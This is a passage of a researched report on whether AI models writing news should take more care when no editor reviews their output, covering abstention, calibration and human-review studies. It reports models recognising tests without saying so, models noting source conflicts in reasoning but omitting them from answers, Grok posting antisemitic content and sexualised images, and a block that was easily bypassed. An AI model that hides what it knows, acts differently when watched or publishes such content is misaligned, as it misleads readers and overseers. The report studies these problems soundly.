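A model may also detect its situation without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the internal activity of six downloadable models to separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 for every model. When each model then answered 1,000 test prompts three times, at least 93.9% of its answers gave no sign that it had recognised a test. A provider therefore couldn't rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it had noticed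 that a story would be published without review.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, found that models answered that they were in a test between 15% and 55% of the time, even when system prompts stated that they were in real use. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms, long sentences and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 points compared with ordinary writing. For three models, the rate was 9 to 31 points higher in versions that reason before answering than in versions that don't.

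A press release about a drug trial has much the same style as those research texts, so the health site's model might treat a truthful statement that there is no editor as a sign of a test. If providers want models to act on what deployers say about review, they will probably have to train them to do so.

None of these experiments asked a model whether a person would review its output. Predicting that is probably harder than recognizing a test, because a request often contains signs that it is a test but may contain no sign that an editor will read the story later. The 80% accuracy in the example above may well be too high for ordinary writing requests.

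### Why a deployer might lie

A deployer knows whether it employs an editor and can tell the model, which cannot infer this on its own. A false statement in a system prompt is also evidence against whoever wrote it, whereas nobody has lied if the model guesses wrong.

But deployers may still lie, and the temptation depends on how much money honesty would cost them. Suppose a site publishes 100 stories a day and earns €3 from each. If it admits it has no editor, the model refuses 20 of them and the site loses €60 a day. Hiring the €10-a-story editor would cost €1,000 a day, while falsely claiming to have one costs nothing unless somebody finds out.

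If a model only runs extra searches when told that no one will review its stories, and those searches cost two cents a story, a site that publishes 100 stories a day would save €2 a day by lying about review. Few owners would risk losing their account to save that much.

Some people break rules like this when nobody can easily check. An experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning randomly assigned some paper reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy of limited use. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, 22.5% of those under the ban later reported using a model.

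The real figure may be higher. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) examined reviewers who had chosen the stricter policy and been assigned to it. The Pangram detector, which is imperfect, classified only 59% of their reviews as human-written. The parallel with publishing is loose, but the result suggests that some of these professionals broke a rule they had asked for.

More specific questions about review might help a little. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist on the use of AI in research. One item covers whether a person reviewed, edited or approved each output or the outputs went into use automatically, and who provided the oversight. A provider could ask its customers the same thing. A customer with no editor can easily write "An editor will check" in a system prompt, but would have to invent more details to name an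 editor for each section of a website.

### Approval that software can verify

Abbas and Xu conclude from their experiment that proof of identity must come from a security system outside the model, never from the conversation. For publishing, that proof could come from the software that runs the website.

The model would send its draft to a queue, where an editor would correct and approve it. The software would then sign the approval for that exact version. Unlike a credential attached to a finished article, this approval would be required for publication, so a story without a matching approval would stay in the queue.

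The model writes the draft before anyone can approve it, so it needs evidence in advance that the approval queue exists and that nobody can skip it. The company that makes the publishing software could sign a short statement, with an expiry date, that a particular website has compulsory approval switched on. The AI provider's servers would verify the signature and pass the result to the model in a field that the deployer can't edit, so the model wouldn't have to judge anybody's honesty.

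The provider could also ask for the approvals afterwards. If a site that claims to review everything requested 500 stories last week and sent back three approvals, the provider can tell that something is wrong without reading any of the stories. Newspapers might reasonably object to sharing even this much with an AI company.

The site's owner could still use the editor's password to run a small program that approves everything unread, or copy the drafts to another website that has no queue. A publisher that runs its own software could sign anything, so providers would have to trust only outside software companies, which would be unfair to careful publishers who built their own systems. The check would work better on businesses that are tempted to skip review than on those determined to cheat.

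### Sora's stricter rules for the public feed

Some products don't have this problem because the company running the model also runs the place where its output appears. OpenAI's Sora app, which opened in September 2025 and closed in April 2026, let people generate short videos and share them in a public feed. All the posts came from OpenAI's model.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes two sets of filters that ran before anyone saw a video. The first blocked requests that broke the rules. The second checked the finished video, its sound and a description of the scene, and blocked violations the first had missed. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to the public feed, which was meant to include only videos suitable for teenagers, regardless of the creator's age.

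OpenAI applied a stricter standard to published output through the software around the model, so the model didn't need to work out where a video was going. A news site could do the same by running its most thorough fact-check whenever the model calls the publishing tool, regardless of any mention of editors in the system prompt.

People reviewed Sora videos mostly after publication. According to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), automated tools scanned everything in the feed, while staff handled user reports and looked for what the tools had missed. OpenAI could then remove a post.

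OpenAI tested the filters on finished videos, using thousands of prompts designed to get past them. The filters blocked 95.1% of videos that broke the rules on violence and gore, and wrongly blocked 3% of acceptable videos in that category. At those rates, if one video in a hundred broke the rules, about three-quarters of the blocked videos would be harmless. Ordinary videos would probably cause fewer false alarms than OpenAI's deliberately difficult ones. OpenAI could tolerate some false alarms because wrongly blocking a video did little harm.

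Filters of this kind are of limited use for news. Software can recognise gore from the picture alone, but checking whether a trial had 240 patients or 420 requires information from outside the sentence. OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive Sora videos likewise depended too much on context for its filters to catch.

### What changed after Grok's public failures

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on Musk's social network X. xAI always knew these replies would be public, so the incidents of 2025 and 2026 had causes other than a failure to anticipate publication.

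In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in replies to people who hadn't asked about it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

Two months later, an update reintroduced an old instruction for Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Its context signals now included other people's posts, which anyone with an account could write.

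xAI paused the replies that evening, removed the old code and rebuilt the system, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It also said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That is a check before publication, presumably by software.

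The published posts then caused a new problem. Willison (2025) recorded that when users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about it calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of earlier versions. Any model that searches the web could have the same problem with unreviewed articles, including its own.

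Small changes to Grok's instructions had large effects. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions The New York Times examined, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Nobody could read every reply before it appeared, but a person could review each change to the system prompt and test it on a sample of replies first. Reviewing those changes may be the most useful job for an editor at a high-volume publisher.

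Around the turn of 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results on X. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an estimate of three million sexualised images in ten days, about 23,000 of which showed children. Such images would be just as unacceptable if an editor reviewed them first, so a rule about unreviewed publication is irrelevant here, and Grok should have refused every request.

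In January, X limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers and blocked everyone from using it to edit real people into revealing clothing. TechSpot noted reports that the block was easy to bypass. Virginia and Oregon have since sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that the team responsible for preventing serious harms from Grok supposedly had two or three members for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three reports. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

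## Do models make fewer errors when told nobody will check?

People who argue for a stricter rule assume that a model can write more accurately when told that no editor will read its story. The model might run more searches, drop doubtful claims or just write "reportedly" more often, and only some of these changes make a story more accurate. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would give models the same writing assignments with and without the notice and count the false claims. But researchers have told models that mistakes have serious consequences, that readers will rely on their text or that caution is welcome, and the results give some idea of what to expect.

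### Writing for a blog and for an official leaflet

The closest experiment comes from the company Faculty AI. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write from a document that was wrong. To make sure the models knew the right answers, they took exam questions in health, economics and psychology and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer, in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia article or a scientific paper.

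Each document came with a low-stakes request, such as updating a personal blog, and a high-stakes one, such as drafting an official leaflet that readers would assume somebody had vetted. The researchers expected a risk-sensitive model to decline or point out the error more often when the stakes were high, the document looked more credible or the subject was health.

None of the five models consistently made fewer errors when told nobody would check, though GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B came closest. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the others. GPT-5.4 usually wrote the text, and when it did, it corrected the false claim at the highest rate of the five.

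A leaflet differs from a blog in its readers, authority and style, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of having no reviewer. It does show that two leading models can react very differently to the same risk.

In a simpler version with multiple-choice questions, only about a third of the answers mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's own knowledge. Gemini and the two downloadable models often identified the conflict while reasoning but left it out of the answer. An automatic site publishes only the answer, so its readers would not be told about the conflict.

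### Stating the cost of a mistake

Most of the other experiments use quiz questions and state the scoring in the prompt, as with the confidence targets described earlier. The researchers test whether the model answers less often as the penalty for a mistake grows.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. A right answer earned one point, and a wrong answer lost between 1 and 100 points, depending on the test. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong 10% of the time loses about nine points per question on average, so it would score better by never answering.

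*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Telling the models to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer changed almost nothing.

Models responded more in a later experiment. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 50%, 75% or 90%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90%, each would still have scored higher by never answering.

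It is unclear why these models responded when the others hardly did. Stating a threshold instead of a penalty probably isn't the reason, since penalties produced similar results in a small comparison in the *Nature* experiment. A model may detect a gap in its knowledge, such as an obscure date, more easily than a mistake in a long calculation.

Instructions can make a model give more wrong answers. Without any scoring rule, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions, got 16% right and got 21% wrong. When told never to abstain, it got 22% right and 77% wrong. A news site that tells its model to fill every field in a template may cause the same kind of guessing.

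The exact wording also has a large effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small downloadable models. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made them abstain slightly less often. The explicit option to abstain changed their behavior much more than the threshold did.

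*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases to find one that worked better. A sentence such as "no editor will read this" could likewise have a strong effect on one model and none on another, so a provider would have to test it on each new release.

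### Is the model's confidence any use?

Whether a model drops the right claims depends partly on its calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true.

A well-calibrated model can still produce inaccurate text. As *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out, a model that got every answer wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated. If a publisher's software discarded the confidence scores and printed the answers, readers would see only errors.

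Models can also be badly calibrated on hard questions. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points.

Even poor confidence estimates can be useful if something other than the model acts on them. Wang and colleagues replaced the models' own decisions about when to answer with a fixed rule, which accepted an answer only if the stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The rule removed most of the loss, but never answering would have scored better, at zero.

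*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested a similar separation within the model. According to Moon's summary, leading models made better decisions when they first answered, then estimated their confidence, and then worked out whether answering was worth the risk. A publisher's software could request those steps one at a time.

A rule applied outside the model needs confidence estimates that suit the material. Moon adjusted each model's confidence using questions with known answers, then used software to choose which answers to keep. At a 50% threshold, the software kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. But when Moon adjusted the estimates on one quiz collection and used them on another, the rule could do worse than never answering. So a site that tuned its software on football results couldn't assume it would work for drug trials.

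### Vaguer, shorter or more accurate

A model can abstain from a quiz question by not answering it. When writing an article, a more careful model might change its wording, make fewer claims or make fewer false ones, and a reader who sees only the finished text may find it hard to tell which of these it did.

Suppose the health site's model would normally write a story with ten claims, two of them false. The story gives the number of patients as 420 instead of 240, and it includes a quotation the lead researcher never said.

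| What the model does | Claims in the story | False claims | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes as usual | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds "may" and "reportedly" throughout | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Cuts four doubtful claims, including the quotation | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Checks the trial report, corrects the number and cuts the quotation | 9 | 0 | 0 |

"The trial reportedly involved some 420 patients" is vaguer than the original sentence and just as wrong. Readers may trust it a little less, but the model has hedged the eight true claims in the same way, so readers can't tell which claims to doubt. Hedging helps when the model hedges only the claims most likely to be wrong, which again depends on calibration.

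The shorter story contains one fewer false claim, but it also leaves out three true ones, perhaps including one about a side effect, and the share of claims that are false only falls from 20% to 17%.

*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable OpenAI model, hedged more and made fewer confident mistakes when the prompt praised caution instead of competence. Its accuracy improved only modestly, and only when it reasoned at length. Prompts that read like an exam lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters, but the gains in accuracy were limited or inconsistent.

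The same researchers asked the model for academic references. When the instructions were lenient, it tended to give none and admit that it was unsure. When they demanded exactly three, it supplied references that were correctly formatted but hedged and unreliable. An editor might catch these, but a site that publishes automatically would include both the references and the hedges.

Moon's results show how many right answers a model can lose by making fewer claims. When the small models had to answer all 500 questions in one set, they got about 240 right and 260 wrong on average. With a 75% threshold and the line offering "I abstain", they got about 38 right and 7 wrong. Nearly all the errors disappeared, but so did five-sixths of the right answers.

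### Training a model to hold back

Training may work better than a warning in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with different penalties for mistakes. With no penalty, the model got 88.6% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of one point nearly halved the errors, to 6.25%, and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of ten points reduced the errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems and got about 63% right.

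The small penalty is clearly worthwhile. The large one removes another 3.5 errors per hundred problems but loses about 25 right answers, a tradeoff that might suit dosing advice but not a match report.

These were separate models, one for each penalty. A provider that wanted a single model to take more care when a deployer said there was no editor would need it to follow instructions about risk. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by putting the penalty in the prompt during training, but the model responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports two explanations for such failures. Some researchers blamed noise from training on too wide a range of targets at once, while others thought one model lacked the capacity to learn them all. The paper's own success with a different training schedule, described earlier, favours the noise explanation.

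A small change to the prompt can also undo trained caution. Moon trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt. At 75%, it answered only 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". Newspapers' style instructions contain many lines like this, so a provider would have to check that they don't undo the caution it had trained.

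### A warning compared with a check

A deployer can add a step that makes the model check its answers instead of asking it to be careful. The *Nature* experiment compared these two approaches on the same questions. In the added step, the model answered each question twice, independently, and judged whether the answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained.

The table gives the average score per question, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining.

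| Model | Neither | Told the scoring rule | Two answers compared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models the rule helped all four. Comparing two answers helped Gemini and GPT-5 considerably more than the rule did, and helped Grok and Claude about as much. Every model did best with both.

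With no stated rule, comparing two answers cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Claude's wrong answers fell from 30% to 20%, and its right answers from 37% to 34%. Both models lost far fewer right answers for each wrong answer they avoided than Moon's small models did. But the four models still got between 9% and 20% of the questions wrong, because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes the check.

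The check takes three requests to the model instead of one. The whole experiment, including grading, cost about $2,779, or roughly three cents per question in each setting. At that rate, checking ten claims in a news story would cost about 30 cents, compared with €10 for the editor in the earlier example.

Asking a model to look harder for mistakes seems to achieve less. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on research manuscripts containing 145 known errors. With the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large found 14% of the errors in one format and 18% in the other. A prompt that stressed verification raised both figures to 25%. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any of the errors that reversed a trend, the kind that would turn a fall in strokes into a rise. Both models are fairly old, and newer ones probably do better.

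It may also help to check the text in a separate session from the one in which the model wrote it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) planted errors in documents and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A second review worked better in a fresh session than in the session that had produced the first review. It also seemed to work better than a single review, but that advantage did not hold up when the researcher repeated the experiment. A site should therefore run its check in a new session, but it can't assume that a second check will find much more.

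Models can do well when they judge claims that somebody has already investigated. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked 29 models about its author's life and then had models judge the answers. The best judges scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of false claims they caught with the share of claims they flagged that were in fact false. Finding an unknown error in a new press release is likely to be harder.

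A site may not need a model to check quotations. CJR's *Can AI Tools Meet Journalistic Standards?* describes tools that cite real authors and books but make up the quotations. Ordinary software can search the cited page and reject a quotation if its exact words aren't there, at almost no cost. It can't detect whether a quotation is misleading out of context, and it needs a page that contains the original text.

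Retrieving a source can even introduce errors. In the multiple-choice part of Luo and colleagues' experiment, models usually switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when given documents that contained the wrong one. If the health site's model checks its story against the company's press release, everything will match. It needs a source that the company didn't write, such as the published trial.

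None of these experiments measured how many false claims such checks remove from full-length news stories, or how telling a model that nobody will review the text affects its errors. Both still need direct tests.

### A test that would answer the question

The researchers could start with a few hundred realistic assignments, such as press releases, council minutes and match statistics. For each one, they would list the facts a good story must contain. Some source material would include a deliberate error, such as a dose ten times too high.

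Every model would then write each story six times, using three system prompts. One would state that an editor will check every fact, another that the site will publish the story immediately without review, and the third would not mention review. With each prompt, the model would write the story once from the source material alone and once with a search tool and quotation-matching software.

Fact-checkers who didn't know which version they were reading would count the false claims, note which were hedged, and count the required facts that were missing. The researchers would log the time, number of searches and cost for each story.

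The test would need to be fairly large. If 41% of stories contained a false claim, as in Russell and colleagues' sample, researchers would need about 360 stories in each of the six groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 31%. At half an hour per story, fact-checking them would take more than 1,000 hours for one model. Researchers would need somewhat fewer stories if they compared ones written from the same assignment. If a newer model made errors in only 10% of stories and the notice reduced this to 7%, each group would need about 1,350 stories.

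Because wording affected Moon's models so much, the researchers should phrase each notice in several ways. They should also add a version that says the story is important without mentioning review. Otherwise they might attribute an effect to the lack of review when any mention of high stakes would have caused it.

If telling a model that nobody will check its output reduced false claims, and the number of missing facts stayed the same, the notice would be an easy improvement. If the model also left out more facts, it might simply be writing less. The notice might also work only when the model has tools, because the model then runs more searches, which a site could require anyway.

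The comparison between promising an editor and saying nothing could matter even more. If models made more errors when told that an editor would check their work than when told nothing, the promise of review would already be making them less careful, as supporters of a single standard fear.

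## How many errors does human review catch?

In the earlier calculation, a model could safely take much less care if its editor caught four errors in five, but hardly any less if the editor caught one in five. In several experiments, people checking AI output caught far fewer than four in five, though results vary a lot with the task.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-written draft reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

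These reviewers had the right training, and 90% of them called the drafts trustworthy. If an editor caught one error in three, the limit in the earlier calculation would be 14%, compared with 10% without one. The study is small, and four planted errors can't represent every kind of mistake.

Journalists have missed AI errors too. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), student and professional journalists used an AI tool to help make short news videos. The finished videos contained 15 major errors, and an editor traced 11 of them to the AI. The journalists had accepted and filmed these 11. The count leaves out any errors they noticed and fixed, so it can't be used to work out what share they caught.

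Invented sources can get past several experts. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. This count, too, leaves out any fabricated citations that reviewers caught. Peer reviewers also don't routinely look up references, so many of them probably never checked the fake ones.

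Review worked far better on medical notes produced by speech recognition. It reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of the research on such tools. A misheard word often looks odd on the page, and a doctor who dictated the note knows what it should say, whereas an editor has neither advantage when checking a fluent article for invented facts.

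### Why reviewers accept mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes two resulting errors: accepting false output and failing to notice a problem that the machine missed.

In one of the clearest experiments, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%.

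The radiologists had all the evidence in front of them and could usually rate the image correctly. An editor reading a story about a drug trial has to find the evidence, which makes it even more tempting to accept the draft.

Reviewers may not catch more errors by waiting for a sentence to feel wrong. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-written text. Their brain responses to invented and accurate words differed only when they recognised the invention.

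Reviewers may also check less as models improve. Suppose a model makes an error in 20% of its stories and an alert editor catches 80% of these errors, so 4% of published stories contain one. A newer model makes an error in only 4% of its stories, but the editor has come to trust it and catches just 10% of them, so 3.6% of published stories still contain an error.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this kind of misplaced trust with an AI model as the reviewer. When the researcher told the model that 3% of drafts contained errors, though the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When it knew the true figure, it looked something up in every review. In the study's units, misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of extra work later. People may respond differently, but they have the same incentive to check less.

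Changing how people review AI writing can help them catch slightly more errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared extra steps meant to make people think before accepting AI writing. People given a step about the AI's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those given what-if questions accepted the most, though the difference was modest.

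### The time it takes to check

An editor who has to approve 200 stories in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If a story has ten claims to check, that leaves about 14 seconds per claim and no time to read the story first. A proper check might take two minutes per claim, or longer if it needs a phone call. At two minutes per claim, one story takes 20 minutes, so an editor can check 24 a day and 200 stories need more than eight editors.

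Newsrooms rarely measure how long human review takes. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three Norwegian news organisations for this figure, and none had measured it. Trattner directs a research centre that two of the organisations help to fund.

The regional daily Bergens Tidende gave estimates for a narrow task. Its reporters write 15 to 20 stories a day, and AI writes a short version of each. The reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the short version, and an editor spends another minute or two on it. Writing it by hand would take three to five minutes. About one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the AI has left out what the reporter thinks matters most.

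So 2.4 minutes can be enough for a reporter to check a summary of a story they have just written, such as the three-sentence summary of the library story. It is far too little for an editor who has never seen the material, as with the health site's story about a new tablet.

Thorough review can also use up the time AI was supposed to save. According to C4TBH, researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 messages between patients and doctors and found that editing an AI reply can take longer than writing one from scratch. A publisher that adopted AI to cut costs therefore has a reason to accept a quicker check.

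Four Norwegian newsrooms studied in *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) required a person to approve AI content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked. But managers at two, Dagbladet and VG, said their organisations needed to become more tolerant of AI errors. The manager at TV2, a broadcaster with public service obligations, was less willing to accept them.

Editors would use their time better if the model listed the claims it couldn't confirm, as suggested earlier. If it listed three, an editor with 2.4 minutes would have 48 seconds for each. But an editor who trusts the list may not check anything else, so the list is useful only if the model is good at identifying which of its claims may be wrong.

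### What McClatchy and Gannett promised

McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newspapers, introduced its Content Scaling Agent in early 2026. The tool uses Anthropic's Claude to turn reporters' published stories into summaries, video scripts and versions for particular audiences. McClatchy told journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

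At a staff meeting that March, one executive called the tool "faster and more accurate than doing it manually", and another said the company needed "more stories" and "more inventory", as TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* reported. According to the tool's information page, people must review its output before publication.

In April the Sacramento Bee used the tool on a story about sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version, as McClatchy's policy required, and missed the mistake. The paper later removed the line without publishing a correction, CJR reported in May.

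McClatchy disputed that account. Greg Farmer, its head of local news, said that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had thought it was unclear which anonymous witness had made a statement. By either account, the reviewers approved a sentence about serious allegations, and the paper soon had to change that sentence.

This case complicates the encouraging estimates from Norway, because the reviewers already knew the story and may have seen what they expected to see. CJR suggests another explanation, that the tool gave reporters the extra work of looking for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

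A different McClatchy tool compiles lists from the newspapers' own articles. One June, the Idaho Statesman reported in one of these lists that a Boise brewery was closing, although it had accurately reported in February that the brewery would stay open. The brewery's co-owner said sales had since fallen by 20% to 50%, depending on the month. Editors usually review these lists, according to The Stranger, but the reporters who wrote the source articles usually don't see them before publication. Union members who checked dozens of published lists found errors in many.

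McClatchy has been reluctant to make human review a binding promise. According to The Stranger, it tentatively agreed at one point to human review of AI content based on its journalists' reporting. But in a draft contract it returned in January 2026, it crossed out a sentence that would have banned publishing AI content without editorial review, according to CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026).

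McClatchy also has fewer people to do the reviewing. In September 2026, it laid off 10 of the 18 reporters and three of the four editors at the Statesman (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*).

Gannett, the owner of USA Today, seems to have skipped human review altogether. In June 2023 an executive told Reuters that the company would not publish AI content "automatically, without oversight". Within months, USA Today and several of Gannett's local papers were running AI-written reports on high school sports that were repetitive, named no players and sometimes had broken formatting. Harrison Dupré, in *Gannett Promised to Be Super Responsible With AI Before Completely Bungling It*, concluded that people had done little or nothing to check them. Anyone who read the reports would have noticed the broken formatting, whereas even reporters who knew the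 story could easily miss the Swalwell error.

### Edited and still wrong

The technology news site CNET provides an unusually complete count of articles with errors that editors missed. In late 2022, its editors outlined 77 short personal finance articles, had an AI tool draft them, and then expanded and edited the drafts. After outsiders found errors in one article, CNET checked all 77 and issued corrections on 41, more than half, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette's running list of such cases. Many of the errors were small, such as incomplete company names, and today's models would probably make fewer.

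In September 2026 the magazine Science removed an article by someone who had impersonated the freelance journalist Caroline Williams and apparently used AI to write it. The real Williams, who saw the first draft, called it clunky and said it took several rounds of editing to make it publishable. Two of the published article's quotations came from other writers' stories. The editing improved the prose and probably made the article more convincing, but it didn't reveal where the quotations came from.

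### What review does besides catching errors

A list of scandals underrepresents the errors that editors catch, because those rarely make the news. Tobitt does include a few cases in which editors caught problems before publication. The Grind, a small Toronto magazine, delayed an issue after its editors suspected that AI had written seven of the articles they had commissioned. The Mississippi Free Press published one column by a fake author, then pulled three more it had planned to run.

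Cleveland's Plain Dealer uses AI to write stories from its reporters' material, and the reporters and an editor then verify the facts and quotations. Atassi, speaking for the newsroom, told CJR that errors come up but none had reached publication. This is the newsroom's own account, and it can only include errors that somebody has noticed.

Even a weak reviewer prevents some harm. In the earlier example of an article with ten claims, errors do 4.5 units of harm on average if nobody reviews it. An editor who catches a third of the errors prevents 1.5 of those units, which may well be worth a few minutes' work.

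An editor can also call someone to check whether a story is true, or stop a story that is accurate but unfair. Local knowledge helps editors catch errors too. One McClatchy list confused the city of Ruston, in Washington state, with the waterfront development Point Ruston, a mistake a resident would probably have spotted.

Review also makes a particular person responsible for the text. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that a free press needs to be able to investigate and correct its own mistakes, and that generative AI threatens this because so much about how it works is unknown. An editor who approved a story can explain the decision and change the procedure. But readers can't hold anyone responsible if the publisher finds an error and quietly deletes the sentence.

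These are good reasons to keep editors, but they don't justify a model taking less care, because an editor who accepts full responsibility for a story can still miss a wrong dose in it.

### Can software check as well as a person?

Automated checkers now find many errors in some kinds of text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because different systems found different errors. The older models described earlier found at most a quarter of the errors in a set of manuscripts.

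Litvak's 71% and the doctors' 33% don't show that software catches more errors than people do, because the texts and errors were different and no human reviewers checked the same papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people in a trial at AAAI, another large AI conference, preferred AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy. That result comes from a survey with 5,834 responses, which measured opinions of the reviews rather than how many errors they caught.

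In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions where the researcher had deleted information from a paper. *For the record* notes that people find omissions hard to spot too, so adding a human reviewer may not catch them. A reporter who has just written the full story is better placed to notice them, since they know what the summary should contain.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which can make a checker useless for rare errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. A closer check put the figure at about 0.14% and found that the original tool had misread the other references it flagged. At that rate, if a checker caught every fake and wrongly flagged only 1% of real references, seven of every eight warnings would be false.

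It makes sense to have both a model and a person check the output. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one AI model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day, and a second model checks them before a journalist does. Trattner reports that across all the newsrooms using this system, the second model rejected about one in six attempts in October 2026. This leaves journalists with fewer bad suggestions to review.

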